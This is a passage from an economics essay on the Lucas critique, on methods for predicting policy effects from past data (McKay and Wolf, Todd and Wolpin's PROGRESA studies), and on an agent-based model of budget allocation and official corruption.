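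Hendry's simulations give a reason to doubt the reassuring evidence. He generated artificial data from an economy with two variables, each depending on the past of both. Halfway through the 120 periods, he changed the sign of almost every coefficient but kept the variables' averages the same. In 1,000 repetitions, a test for a break at the correct date detected it less than a quarter of the time. An adviser needs the coefficients that changed to predict the effects of a policy, and would sometimes have got the direction of those effects wrong by fitting a single model to all the data.

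A failure to find instability is therefore weak evidence of stability, in both forward-looking and backward-looking models. Lucas argued that a model with a good forecasting record can be useless for comparing policies. Hendry adds that a model with a bad record can still be useful for this. For example, if only the average level of inflation has jumped, a one-point change in the interest rate may have the same effect as before.

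### Right in principle, minor in practice?

The economists whose models Lucas attacked mostly accepted his logic. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017) describes how Keynesian economists, who thought governments could steady the economy through spending and interest rates, asked when the problem was large enough to matter. Franco Modigliani agreed that policy could change the structure of the economy but said he objected to how this principle was applied. The French economist Edmond Malinvaud thought people took account of a policy change only when it affected them directly. He complained that Lucas's followers had ignored good opportunities to test the idea, such as the new rules for setting wages in France in the early 1980s.

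Stanley Fischer wrote in 1983 that the practical importance of the Lucas critique "should have been demonstrated rather than asserted". Lucas had already protested to him in a private letter that there was a mountain of evidence, and Fischer had replied that Lucas had given only examples. Both had a point, because Lucas's calculations show how large the effect would be if people behaved as he assumed, but not whether they do.

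Younger Keynesians later ran tests. Blinder used an equation in which inflation depends on unemployment and on inflation in earlier quarters. The weights on past inflation stand for people's expectations, so they should have changed if people had learned during the 1970s that inflation would stay high. Blinder found no significant change in the weights in data from 1955 to 1987.

Olivier Blanchard used Volcker's campaign against inflation as an experiment. He took a Phillips curve that a commercial forecasting firm had estimated in 1978, added later years one at a time, and found that the coefficients hardly moved, at least until 1982. He did the same for the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates, which did break down. Blanchard warned that the Phillips curve might have been stable because people went on forming expectations in the old way, or because expectations had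 never mattered much for wages.

The contrast fits Malinvaud's view rather well. Bond traders make their living by predicting what the central bank will do, while most people who negotiate wages follow it less closely. If this is right, an evaluator should worry most about parameters that describe people who watch the policy closely and have a lot at stake. The district officials in the road example are such people, since their income depends on knowing how often the auditors come.

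The Keynesian tests don't show that the critique is minor for development policy. They concern changes in how one rich country's central bank managed interest rates, and most households were already used to rates rising and falling. A programme that opens the first bank in a village changes far more of the decisions people there have to make. Low power is also a concern, because a test that misses large changes in a simulation can miss them in the Phillips curve too.

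Christopher Sims, an American econometrician, offered a different defence of the older methods. In *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models* (1982), he wrote that many macroeconomists had come to think it unjustifiable to project the effects of several policies and choose the best, and that some even blamed this practice for the combination of high inflation and low economic activity. In Sergi's summary, Sims objected that changes of rule are a very small part of what policy makers do, and that the traditional models still worked well for the rest.

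Suppose a central bank has changed its interest rate by a quarter or half a point forty times in ten years. If it considers another quarter-point change, people have no reason to think that the rules are different, so the bank can estimate the effects from the previous forty changes. In Lucas's notation, $\lambda$ has not changed, so neither has $\theta$. Sims later recalled in *Monetary Policy Models* that many economists had instead concluded from Lucas that they had nothing useful to say about a central bank's monthly decisions.

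The argument is strong for decisions within the range people already know, such as a ministry raising the school budget from 4.0 to 4.2 per cent of national income after years of similar adjustments. It would not cover the abolition of school fees, because parents have never made decisions in a country without them. Even a series of familiar decisions can add up to something new. If the central bank cuts its rate twelve times in a row, people will at some point conclude that it has stopped caring about inflation.

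### Building a new rule out of past surprises

Under certain conditions, economists can use policy surprises of the kind Sims had in mind to work out what a change of rule would do. A policy surprise is an unexpected departure from the government's usual rule. In 1995, Sims and Tao Zha proposed imitating a new rule with a series of surprises. At each date, the analyst adds the surprise needed to bring the interest rate to the level the new rule requires, and uses past data to calculate the effects.

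This gives the wrong answer in Fujiwara and Pagan's small economy. The table shows the effects of an oil shock under the bank's old rule, of a surprise one-point rise in the interest rate, and of an announcement that the bank will add one point next quarter. The bank keeps reacting to inflation in the meantime, so the interest rate itself moves by less than a point.

| | Interest rate, first quarter | Interest rate, second quarter | Inflation, first quarter | Inflation, second quarter |
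|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the old rule | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Surprise rise now | 0.48 | 0 | −0.48 | 0 |
| Rise announced for next quarter | −0.25 | 0.48 | −0.22 | −0.48 |

The method of Sims and Zha holds the interest rate constant after an oil shock with a surprise cut in the first quarter and another in the second. It gives first-quarter inflation of 1.47, but inflation would be 1.99 under a real commitment to a constant rate. The method's figure is about 26% too low because people in the first quarter still expect the bank to return to its old rule and fight inflation in the second.

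McKay and Wolf's solution is to use announced cuts as well as surprise ones, and to apply everything on the first day. Here the analyst needs 2.19 units of surprise cut and 1.1 units of announced cut. Together they cancel the rise in the interest rate in both quarters, and people know from the start that it won't rise. First-quarter inflation is then $0.70 + 1.04 + 0.25 = 1.99$, exactly what the full model gave. This time the analyst needed only the effects in the table, not $\beta$, $\delta$ or any equation of the model. An econometrician could in principle measure all those effects under the old rule.

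The method relies on an assumption that Wolf calls "instrument sufficiency" in the teaching slides *Evaluating Policy Counterfactuals*. The assumption is that people respond to the current and expected future path of the policy instrument, not to the reason for it. A household that expects interest rates of 3, 4 and 5 per cent behaves the same way whether those rates result from a new rule or from surprises under the old one. McKay and Wolf show that many standard DSGE models have this property, including models with very different kinds of households.

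In Lucas's own example of the Phillips curve, the same path of policy has different effects under different rules, because the rule changes what people infer from the prices they see. When the government begins to manage demand more erratically, sellers respond less to any given price rise. McKay and Wolf name this kind of model as the main exception to their result.

They also assume that the economy is linear, so a surprise twice as large has twice the effect, in good times and bad. The method is therefore suited to comparing ways of smoothing out booms and recessions, but not to studying changes in the economy's long-run position. McKay and Wolf give a change in the inflation target as an example, so the method can't be used to answer the old question of whether permanently higher inflation would permanently lower unemployment.

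### How much past surprises can show

When the effects of a shock last for many quarters, the analyst needs a separate kind of surprise for each quarter ahead. McKay and Wolf had two kinds for the United States. Christina and David Romer had measured surprises that moved interest rates only briefly, and Mark Gertler and Peter Karadi had measured surprises that moved them more gradually. Two kinds are usually too few to match the new rule exactly, so McKay and Wolf chose the combination that came closest and reported how far off it was.

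They applied this to a fall in investment caused by bad news about technology. Combinations of the two kinds of surprise could imitate several rules fairly well, including one that reacts strongly to inflation and output. No combination could imitate a constant interest rate, because the rate still fell considerably even in the best one.

Fujiwara and Pagan doubt that anyone can measure the required effects reliably. Their small model economy has three kinds of shock (oil, surprises and announcements) but only two observed series, and nobody can recover three shocks from two series without knowing the model's structure. McKay and Wolf avoid this problem by using surprises that other researchers measured with outside information. Fujiwara and Pagan accept that outside information could work under strong assumptions, but they find those assumptions questionable. They also point out that monetary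 policy may affect the economy through channels other than the interest rate, in which case instrument sufficiency fails.

The approach shares another weakness with the older methods. It requires households and firms to have responded to policy in the same way throughout the years from which the surprises are taken. Hendry's simulation suggests that an analyst might not notice if their responses had changed.

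McKay and Wolf have since accepted that the evidence on surprises has a large gap. Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, conclude that nearly all available measures, including Gertler and Karadi's, concern fairly short-lived changes in interest rates. They therefore take the effects of brief changes from data, and use DSGE models only to extend them to changes that last longer or lie further ahead.

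The models made little difference for two of their three questions. One was whether the Federal Reserve could have made output steadier since the Second World War, and they found that it could have, by a good deal. The other was what it would have done in the recession after 2008 if interest rates could have gone well below zero. Both depend mainly on near-term interest rates, which the data cover.

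The models mattered for the third question, which concerned the inflation that began in 2021. Caravello and colleagues expected this inflation to last, so the answer depended on the effects of interest rates several years ahead. In standard models, the central bank could have lowered inflation at once by promising higher rates later, with little or no short-run loss of output. In a model where firms give less weight to the distant future when they set prices, the promise had almost no effect. Both kinds of model fit the evidence on brief changes in interest rates equally well. It hardly mattered whether the model had one typical household or many different ones.

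The assumption about how people form expectations therefore determines a model's predictions where there are no data, even after decades of work on preferences and technology. A model can describe what households want very well and still predict badly because it is wrong about how far ahead they look or how they learn.

### What a developing country would need

A central bank in a developing country could use McKay and Wolf's method to decide how sharply to react when food prices jump. It would need consistent quarterly figures for inflation, output and interest rates, and an estimate of how food prices behave under its present rule. It would also need at least two kinds of past policy surprise with different timing, such as sudden changes it soon reversed and changes it announced in advance that people believed. To identify these surprises, it would need records of its staff's forecasts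 before each decision, or prices from a financial market that reacts to its announcements. Many countries have neither, or have them for only a few years. Fifteen years of quarterly data give 60 observations, half as many as in the simulation where Hendry's test usually failed to detect the break.

The road ministry would find this more difficult. It might have the right kinds of surprise if some districts had unexpectedly received money for one year and others a promise of money for five. But officials respond to auditors as well as to money, so the path of spending is not enough to predict their behaviour. The ministry could treat the number of audits as a second instrument, but it would then need past surprises in audits too. Extending the programme from a few districts to all of them would also be a large and permanent change, and linear methods predict the effects of such changes poorly.

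Researchers have a much better chance of checking their predictions about a programme for poor families than their predictions about monetary policy. The programme can be introduced in some villages and not in others, which lets researchers compare thousands of households. A country has only one central bank, and its policy can surprise people only a limited number of times in a decade.

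## How well have the effects of development programmes been predicted before launch?

Evaluating a programme for poor families also takes a smaller model than evaluating monetary policy. To predict whether a payment will bring more children into school, an economist doesn't have to explain inflation or measure everything parents care about. Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that a model for evaluating a policy need contain only what stays fixed under that policy, a principle economists call Marschak's maxim. Todd and Wolpin (2006) built on it in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs* to predict the effect of a school subsidy using data on families who had never received one.

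### Finding a family that faces the same choice

Suppose a family has an income of 100 a month, and its child could earn another 40. The family has 140 if the child works and 100 if the child goes to school. The government is considering a subsidy of 15 a month for each child in school, which would raise the family's income to 115 if the child goes to school.

No family in the records has received the subsidy. But a family with an income of 115 whose child could earn 25 has 115 + 25 = 140 if the child works and 115 if the child goes to school. The first family would face the same choice with the subsidy, so the analyst can predict its decision from families like the second, as in the earlier example of unmarried mothers and a welfare benefit.

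In symbols, let $y$ be the family's income, $w$ the child's wage and $\tau$ the subsidy, with $s = 1$ if the child goes to school and $s = 0$ if the child works. With the subsidy, the family can spend

$$y + w(1-s) + \tau s = (y+\tau) + (w-\tau)(1-s).$$

The right-hand side is what an unsubsidised family could spend with an income of $y+\tau$ and a child wage of $w-\tau$. The analyst makes this comparison for every family in the data and averages the differences in attendance.

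The same comparison can be used to calculate the cost. If 60 per cent of children in families like the first go to school now, and 70 per cent in families like the second, the programme is predicted to raise attendance by 10 percentage points. The government would pay 15 a month to 70 of every hundred families, including the 60 that would have sent their child to school anyway, so each additional pupil would cost 105 a month.

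School was already free for every family in the Mexican data that Todd and Wolpin used, so they relied on differences in child wages in place of differences in the price of school. In line with Marschak's maxim, they did not have to estimate how much parents value education, because their method requires only that the subsidy leave this unchanged.

### When the match fails

The two families no longer match if the child can also stay at home, neither working nor going to school. A child at home brings in neither a wage nor a subsidy, so the first family would have 100 and the second 115. Staying at home is more attractive for the second family, so an analyst who used that family as a guide would probably predict too little schooling.

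As in the welfare example, the match also fails if taking part brings stigma or pride, or if parents' enthusiasm for school varies with what their children could earn. Some subsidies can't be matched to any combination of income and wages. For example, if a subsidy pays more for a child's second year of school when the child also attended the first, no unsubsidised family faces the same choices.

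Sometimes the right family doesn't exist. In the example, a subsidy of 35 would require families whose children could earn only 5. To predict the effect of such a subsidy, the analyst has to assume a mathematical form for families' preferences and extrapolate from it.

### The test in Mexico

In 1997 the Mexican government began PROGRESA, a programme that paid mothers whose children attended school regularly. The payments ranged from 70 pesos a month for a child in third grade to 255 for a girl in ninth. To evaluate the programme, the government randomly chose 320 of 506 rural villages to start in 1998. The other 186 joined almost two years later.

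Todd and Wolpin made their prediction using only the villages that had to wait for the programme. They used the local wage of a day labourer, typically about 550 pesos a month, to estimate what a child could earn. The table compares the predicted effects on enrolment with those measured in the experiment, in percentage points.

| | Effect in the experiment | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–13 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
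| Girls aged 14–15 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| All girls aged 12–15 | 11.3 | 8.9 |
| Boys aged 12–13 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| Boys aged 14–15 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| All boys aged 12–15 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

The predictions for girls are impressive for a method that used no data on subsidised children. They are somewhat low but correctly show a larger effect on the older girls. Two large errors in opposite directions cancel out in the prediction for all boys, which makes it look just as good. Todd and Wolpin conclude that their predictions usually come within 30 per cent of the experimental effect, but this is true of only three of the six rows. In the journal version (Todd and Wolpin 2008), the predictions for boys tend to be too high, so the results for boys seem to depend on details of the sample or the method.

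Some of the error is probably due to chance. Each of the narrower age groups contains only about 200 children, and in a group that small, chance can easily move an attendance rate by three percentage points.

The method also works for fewer children as the subsidy grows. With the actual subsidies, about a tenth of the children had no comparable family in the data. When Todd and Wolpin tried subsidies 50 per cent larger, nearly 40 per cent of the girls and around 60 per cent of the boys had none. The method compares each child with one whose wage is lower by the amount of the subsidy. A girl in ninth grade would have received about 380 pesos, more than the lowest village wage of 330, so a girl in that village could only be matched with a child whose wage was negative.

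### A fuller model of the family

Todd and Wolpin had already built a much more detailed model to study bigger changes. They presented it in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (2003) and later published it in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006). In the model, a married couple decides each year whether to have another baby and whether each child will go to school, stay at home or, from the age of 12, work for pay. The couple looks ahead, so a payment for ninth grade can be a reason to keep a child in seventh grade.

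Todd and Wolpin estimated the model on families in the villages that had to wait for payments, and on families in the other villages before payments began. They held out the data on families who received payments in 1998 and used it only to test the predictions.

For girls aged 12 to 15, the model predicted an effect of about 10 points. The experimental estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3 points, depending on whether the comparison was between villages, between years or both. The model predicted an effect of similar size for boys, but the experimental estimates were smaller and mostly not statistically distinguishable from zero. However, the sample contained only landless families. Among all families, the experimental effects on boys were about as large as those on girls, so the model may have been less wrong about boys than this comparison suggests.

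Its predictions were worst for children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. It overstated attendance by 7.2 percentage points for the girls in this group and 8.4 for the boys. These children are much less likely than others to be in school, so a ministry would particularly want accurate predictions for them.

Todd and Wolpin then used the model to compare subsidies that nobody had tried. Nearly all children already attended grades three to five, so payments for those grades did little to raise attendance. The model predicts that dropping them and raising the later payments by 43 per cent would increase the programme's effect on years of schooling by about a quarter, at the same total cost. A bonus of 30,000 pesos for finishing ninth grade would cost about 50 per cent more than the original programme and add less schooling on average. The experiment cannot directly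 test either prediction, because every village in it had the same schedule of payments.

### Is a peso of subsidy the same as a peso of wages?

In *Education Choices in Mexico*, Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010) used the subsidised villages to estimate their model instead of holding them out. This let them test an assumption that Todd and Wolpin had to make, that a subsidy affects the schooling decision in the same way as an equal cut in what the child could earn. They rejected it, finding that in their model of boys aged 10 to 16, a peso of subsidy carries about four times the weight of a peso of wages.

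They suggest two explanations. Money may be worth more or less to a family depending on whether the child is working. Or it may matter who receives the money, since PROGRESA paid mothers, while a child's wages may go to the child or to either parent.

In the experiment, the programme raised these boys' enrolment by 5.0 points. The full model gives 4.7, but it was estimated with data from the subsidised villages, so this figure measures fit, not prediction. When Attanasio and colleagues estimated a version on the other villages alone, treating subsidies and wages as equivalent, it gave 3.1. Only this second figure could have been produced before the launch, and it is almost two fifths too low.

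The experimental figure has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the true effect could easily be anywhere from about 1.5 to 8.5, and the experiment doesn't rule out a figure of 3.1. The direct test of whether subsidies and wages have equal weight is stronger evidence against the simpler model.

In their 2020 survey, Todd and Wolpin reply that Attanasio and colleagues did not fully specify the family's decision problem, so the model can't be distinguished from one in which the programme has no direct effect on how families feel about school. If they are right, the cause of the difference is unsettled, but the prediction from the unsubsidised villages is still just as low.

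The benchmark also depends on which families are included. For boys aged 12 to 15, Attanasio and colleagues report an experimental effect of 6.6 points, compared with 2.8 in the matching study, which left out families with a self-employed parent. A prediction of 5 points would be too low compared with the first estimate and too high compared with the second.

Both models suggest it would be better to move the money from primary to secondary school. According to Attanasio and colleagues, this could almost double the effect on enrolment at no extra cost. The Mexican government later piloted two versions of the programme without primary school grants. Agreement between two such different models is reassuring, but would be more so if they had used data from different places.

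### Simpler simulations

Few ministries could build a model of a couple's decisions over their whole marriage. In *How do ex ante simulations compare with ex post evaluations?*, Leite, Narayan and Skoufias (2011) tested a much simpler model on programmes in Mexico and Ecuador. In their model, a family chooses for each child between school, school combined with work, and no school. The family considers only the present and decides about each child separately, so the analyst doesn't need records that follow families over time. Using surveys from before the programmes began, they report that "certain impacts" matched the experimental results well. However, a ministry can't know before launch which of its predictions will be accurate.

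*How Good Are Ex Ante Program Evaluation Techniques?* (Bornhorst, 2009) tested a simulation on PROGRESA. The simulation correctly predicted a bigger effect on girls than on boys, but tended to overstate the effects. The actual effects were within its confidence intervals, though this is less informative if the intervals are wide. An interval from 1 to 12 points, for example, would contain most of the effects researchers measured in Mexico, but would be little help to a ministry deciding how many classrooms to build.

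The errors go in both directions. Bornhorst's simulation overestimated effects, while the matching method underestimated them for girls and Attanasio and colleagues' simpler model underestimated them for boys. An analyst therefore can't make such predictions reliable by scaling them all up or down.

### A prediction in the wrong direction

The most serious failure concerns food. When people become richer, they usually spend more on food, but it takes up a smaller share of their budget. Economists call the relationship between total spending and the share spent on a good an Engel curve. In 2013, Manuela Angelucci and Orazio Attanasio used one to study PROGRESA in Mexican cities, where the programme was available in some areas but not others. According to Todd and Wolpin, the estimated curve implied that the payments would lower the share of spending on food, but the share rose.

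Suppose a family spends 1,000 a month, including 600 on food, and then receives and spends another 200. If the food share falls from 60 to 57 per cent, as an Engel curve might suggest, the family spends 84 more on food. If the share rises to 63 per cent, it spends 156 more. In that case, a health ministry that relied on the curve would expect about half the improvement in diets that it got. The programme would do better than predicted here, but a ministry whose model gets the direction of change wrong could just as easily miss a harm.

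Angelucci and Attanasio also estimated the curve for families in the programme, before and after it began, and its parameters changed substantially. This is the parameter instability that Lucas warned about, although expectations need not have changed. They attribute it to the curve's assumption that a family acts like one person with one set of wishes. Husbands and wives may want different things, and PROGRESA gave its money to women. If wives buy more food when they control more of the budget, 200 pesos from the programme will have a different effect from 200 pesos paid by a husband's employer.

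They checked this with families headed by single women, where there is no husband to bargain with, and found that the parameters stayed the same after the programme began. This result also counts against the explanation that PROGRESA's compulsory nutrition classes for mothers changed what families wanted to eat. Single mothers had to attend the same classes, so if the classes were the main cause, their curve should have moved too. The evidence is only suggestive, because a smaller group gives a less sensitive test and single mothers may differ from other women in other ways.

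Before the programme, nobody was paying large sums to wives in particular, so an analyst could not have learned the effect of doing so from the old data. The analyst would have had to ask beforehand who would receive the money, and to find other evidence that the recipient made a difference.

The failure also makes the school predictions harder to trust. Matching assumes that a family cares only about how much money it has in each case, an assumption that failed for food. Attanasio and colleagues' result on subsidies and wages suggests that it was at least partly wrong for schooling too, even though the predictions for girls were fairly accurate.

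### Why modellers should not see all the data

A modeller who can see all the data will usually try several versions of a model and keep the one that fits best. Suppose 20 versions are all useless, but each has an independent 5 per cent chance of matching the experimental effect by luck. There is then a 64 per cent chance that at least one will match. If the modeller must choose one version before seeing the data on the subsidised families, the chance of a lucky match is only 5 per cent.

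A randomised experiment provides an especially good holdout sample. Because the government chose the villages by lot, subsidised and unsubsidised families should be alike on average, even in ways that surveys don't measure. If a prediction is off by more than chance would explain, the cause is probably an error in the model, not a difference between the two groups.

Holding data back for testing leaves the modeller with less to learn from. Frank Schorfheide and Wolpin studied this trade-off by imagining a policymaker who hires two modellers and rewards the one whose model fits better. In their numerical example, the policymaker did best by giving the modellers only the treated or only the untreated half of the sample and keeping the other half to test the models. Researchers can also test a model on the holdout sample first and then estimate it again on the full sample.

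Which half is better to hold out depends on the programme. Todd and Wolpin give the example of a study by Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan of teachers in rural India who often missed work. In 60 of 120 schools, chosen at random, teachers had to prove their attendance with a photograph at the start and end of each day. They received their normal pay for 20 days a month, 5 per cent more for each extra day and 5 per cent less for each day short of 20, up to ten days. With five days left in the month, a teacher who had come only twice could no longer earn more than the minimum, so had no financial reason to come again that month, while one who had come 15 times still earned more for each day worked.

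The programme introduced both a new pay scheme for teachers and camera monitoring. A model estimated on the ordinary schools could have predicted the effect of the money but not of the camera. Duflo and colleagues therefore estimated their model on the schools with the programme and held out the others. Two versions of the model did about equally well, so the test narrowed the choice but didn't settle it. They used the model to design a pay scheme that should produce the same attendance for 22 per cent less money. But their test used data from the new policy to predict outcomes under the old one, which a ministry can't do before it launches its programme.

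A model can predict well in one place and badly in another. Jeremy Lise, Shannon Seitz and Jeffrey Smith used data on people outside a Canadian programme to predict how many welfare recipients would find work if the government topped up their wages. Their predictions were very good for British Columbia but too high for New Brunswick, where looking for work seems to have been harder.

Holdout samples also work best when the modeller doesn't know what is in them. By the time Todd and Wolpin made their predictions for PROGRESA, Paul Schultz had already reported its experimental effects on enrolment. Even a scrupulous researcher who knows the answer may stop improving a model once it comes close. All the predictions for PROGRESA described here are reconstructions of what an analyst could have said before 1998. Daniel McFadden avoided this problem in the 1970s by forecasting ridership on San Francisco's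 new rail system before it was built and later checking the forecast against actual travel. Development agencies could do the same by publishing their predictions before a programme's first payment.

### What a test in villages leaves out

Attanasio and colleagues found that child wages rose by about 6 per cent in PROGRESA villages, probably because fewer children were looking for work. In the first example, this would raise the child's wage from 40 to 42.4, and the extra 2.4 would offset about a sixth of the subsidy of 15. The matching method leaves out this increase, but the experimental effect includes it because whole villages received the programme together. A model that leaves out the wage increase can therefore match the experiment only if another error offsets the omission. When Attanasio and colleagues allowed for the increase, the prediction from their simpler model was even further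 below the experimental effect.

A programme may also affect families who receive nothing from it, for example if children stay at school because their friends do. A model that treats each family separately would leave out this spillover. In PROGRESA villages, boys whose families were not poor enough to receive anything had enrolment about 8 points higher than similar boys elsewhere, but the difference already existed in 1997, before any payments. Once Attanasio and colleagues allowed for this, the effect was no longer significant.

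The families who had to wait could also have distorted the test if they knew that payments were coming and kept their children at school in preparation. Their villages would then no longer have shown what life was like without the programme. Neither team found clear signs that this happened.

Predictions that are accurate on average can also fail to show who misses out. Anagol, Fujiwara and Navarrete (2025), in *Conditioning Out the Poor?*, reanalysed five randomised cash programmes and found that between 9 and 37 per cent of eligible recipients failed to meet the conditions. Those who failed were typically poorer to begin with. Suppose 70 of 100 eligible families send their children to school and receive 20 each. For the same money, the government could give all 100 families 14 each without conditions. The choice depends on how much extra schooling the condition produces and how much 14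 would mean to the 30 families who get nothing under the conditional programme. A model that has passed a test on average enrolment helps only with estimating the extra schooling.

The largest gap is in scale, between a few hundred villages and a whole country. By the end of 1999, PROGRESA covered 2.6 million households, about 40 per cent of all rural families in Mexico. At that scale, secondary schools may run short of teachers and classrooms, and the reward for schooling may change. Attanasio and colleagues point out that education hardly raises wages within these villages, so pupils benefit from it mainly by moving to towns. A few hundred educated migrants will not affect wages in towns, but hundreds of thousands might lower wages for people who have finished secondary school and so weaken the incentive to finish it. Attanasio and colleagues' model does not include this effect, because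 the reward in it depends only on how many years a child completes, not on how many other children do the same.

A government can't exclude half of its economy from a national policy to check a prediction, so economists can't test DSGE models or growth regressions the way Todd and Wolpin tested their model. Nobody has yet run a comparable test of Castañeda and Guerrero's model, in which governments learn how to divide a national budget while officials learn how much of it they can keep.

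## How can a model of learning replace fixed parameters?

The prediction for the roads failed because the analyst treated the officials' share $s$ as fixed at 0.5, but it fell to 0.2. Castañeda and Guerrero propose replacing such a number with a function that describes how officials learn what they can get away with. The share can then change with the policy, and the prediction still holds as long as officials keep learning in the same way. They mean this as a reply to Mises as well as to Lucas. People's knowledge changes, as the Austrians insist, but the way they acquire it may change much less.

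Castañeda and Guerrero think economists are better equipped to model learning than they were when Mises and Lucas wrote. Experiments in economics and psychology have since shown much about how people learn, and computers can simulate many people learning at once. They use an agent-based model, which simulates many decision-makers following stated rules and derives the results for the whole economy from their interaction.

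### When a policy changes how people see the world

Castañeda and Guerrero write a person's action as $a$, the policy as $p$ and the person's perception of the world as $\omega$. A decision rule can then take one of two forms:

$$a(p,\omega) \qquad \text{or} \qquad a(p,\omega(p)).$$

A new policy changes the costs and benefits that a person faces under either decision rule, $a(p,\omega)$ or $a(p,\omega(p))$, but it changes how the person thinks the world works only under the second. Castañeda and Guerrero call rules of the second form endogenous because the policy can shift them.

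Their fuel tax shows the difference, though the figures here are invented. A household buys 100 litres a month. In the past, when the price rose by 10 per cent because of the world oil market, the household bought 3 litres less. The government now adds a tax that raises the price by 10 per cent. If the household's decision rule is $a(p,\omega)$, it will buy 97 litres. If it also takes the tax as a sign of hard times and cuts back by another 5 litres to save money, it will buy 92.

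In the notation of calculus, the full response to the policy is

$$\frac{da}{dp} = \frac{\partial a}{\partial p} + \frac{\partial a}{\partial \omega}\,\frac{d\omega}{dp}.$$

The term $\partial a/\partial p$ is the direct response to the price, here 3 litres, and the old data are enough to estimate it. The remaining 5 litres come from the change in perception. The old data give no information about this part, because a tax had never raised the price before. McKay and Wolf's method for monetary policy would fail here too, because the household cares about the reason for the price rise as well as the price.

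Castañeda and Guerrero distinguish three channels through which a policy can change $\omega$, which they call expectations, preferences and social learning.

The household that starts to save illustrates the expectations channel, the one Lucas had in mind. Even the direction of the effect can be hard to guess. Another household might expect the tax to shrink the government's deficit and so keep inflation down, and therefore worry less.

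The preferences channel operates if the tax makes people care more about the environment, so that they want less fuel at any price. Repealing the tax would be one way to tell the two channels apart. A household that had cut back out of fear would probably return to 100 litres, while one that had come to dislike burning fuel might not. Policies can also weaken preferences that a government wants to keep. *Policy Prioritisation, Complexity, and Agent Computing*, a chapter of Guerrero and Castañeda's (2024) book on development, cites research showing that material incentives can crowd out public-spirited behaviour. For example, a village that has always repaired its own footpath may stop doing so for free once the government starts paying for repairs.

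In the social learning channel, people respond to what others do, as when anger at the tax spreads into a boycott, so behaviour can keep changing long after the policy has stopped changing. Suppose 2 per cent of drivers stop buying fuel in the first month, and the number doubles every month. Average purchases are 95 litres in the first month, close to the 97 that the old data predict, but fall to 81 by the fourth. An evaluator who checked the prediction after a month would have been satisfied with it.

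Castañeda and Guerrero describe social learning as conformity to a norm, but they use "norm" loosely, to mean average behaviour that affects what each person does. In this sense, a country where many people eat no meat has a norm of vegetarianism, even if individuals keep taking it up and dropping it. People may also save more when others save, or join a protest once the crowd is big enough.

The model focuses on a norm of corruption. An official who steals far more than anyone else is likely to cause a scandal, but the same theft might go unnoticed in a country where most officials steal as much.

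### Budgets and indicators

The model comes from an earlier paper, *How do governments determine policy priorities?* (Castañeda, Chávez-Juárez and Guerrero, 2018). It divides the government into a central authority, which one can think of as the finance ministry, and officials who each run one policy area. Each area has an indicator $I_i$, scaled from 0 (worst outcome) to 1 (best), and a target $T_i$ that the government wants to reach. The central authority gives official $i$ a budget $P_i$. The official spends $C_i$ of it as intended and diverts the rest, $D_i = P_i - C_i$.

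Castañeda and colleagues mostly call diversion "corruption", but it doesn't have to involve theft. In their example, an official gives a contract to a familiar firm to avoid the work of running a proper bidding process.

The indicator moves towards its target according to

$$I_{i,t} = I_{i,t-1} + \gamma\,(T_i - I_{i,t-1})\Big(C_{i,t} + \sum_j C_{j,t}A_{ji}\Big).$$

The number $\gamma$ measures how effective public spending is in the country. $A_{ji}$ is the spillover from area $j$ to area $i$, such as the benefit to schools when children can reach them by road. Each round of spending closes part of the remaining gap between the indicator and its target.

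An example country with two policy areas, roads and schools, is enough to show how a round works. Let $\gamma = 0.5$ and the total budget be 1. Spending on roads helps schools, with a spillover of 0.25, but spending on schools has no effect on roads.

| | Roads | Schools |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Spent as intended | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Diverted | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Indicator before | 0.30 | 0.45 |
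| Target | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Indicator after | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The road indicator rises by $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.10$. Effective spending on schools, including the spillover from roads, is $0.30 + 0.25 \times 0.40 = 0.40$, so the school indicator rises by $0.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.40 = 0.05$. A quarter of the effective spending on schools comes from the road official, but the school official gets the credit for it. Castañeda and colleagues point out that spillovers can hide an official's poor performance in this way.

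Each indicator closes a fifth of the gap to its target. If the same amounts reached the roads in every round, the road gap would take 11 rounds to fall from 0.5 to below 0.05, or 7 if the official stole nothing. In this version of the model, corruption delays progress but can't stop it, because any steady spending eventually brings an indicator as close to its target as one likes. A round stands for one cycle of spending, possible scandal and budget revision, and a country might go through many such cycles in a year.

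### What an official gains

An official gets status from a good indicator and money from diversion, and loses part of the total if the government discovers the diversion:

$$F_{i,t} = (1 - \theta_{i,t} f_{R,t})(I_{i,t} + D_{i,t}).$$

Here $\theta_{i,t}$ is 1 if the government catches official $i$ in that round and 0 if it doesn't, and $f_{R,t}$ measures how well the courts punish people whom the government has caught. Let $f_R = 0.5$. The road official's benefit is then $0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60$ without a scandal and 0.30 with one. (The published algorithm computes benefits just before it updates the indicators, which would make these figures 0.50 and 0.25. The numbers here follow the equations.)

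The official is strongly tempted to steal, because an extra 0.1 spent on roads in this round would have raised the indicator by only 0.025, while an extra 0.1 stolen is worth the full 0.1. But a better road keeps giving the official status in later rounds, without the need to steal again each time.

### The chance of getting caught

The central authority can't see how much an official diverts. It relies on signals from society, such as newspaper investigations and leaked documents, and bigger thefts are harder to hide. The probability that it catches official $i$ is

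$$\Pr(\theta_{i,t}=1) = f_{C,t}\,\frac{D_{i,t}}{\sum_j D_{j,t}},$$

where $f_{C,t}$ measures how well the country monitors corruption. Let $f_C = 0.6$. The road official has taken 0.2 of the 0.3 that has gone missing, so the probability is $0.6 \times 0.2/0.3 = 0.40$. If the school official had diverted 0.3 instead of 0.1, the probability for the road official would have been $0.6 \times 0.2/0.5 = 0.24$. The road official does exactly the same thing in both cases, but is much safer when a colleague steals more.

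This is where the norm of corruption enters the model. The road official simply experiences fewer scandals when others are more corrupt. The officials don't know that there is a norm, and nobody in the model watches or imitates a colleague. This is a narrower kind of social learning than in the boycott, where drivers talk to each other.

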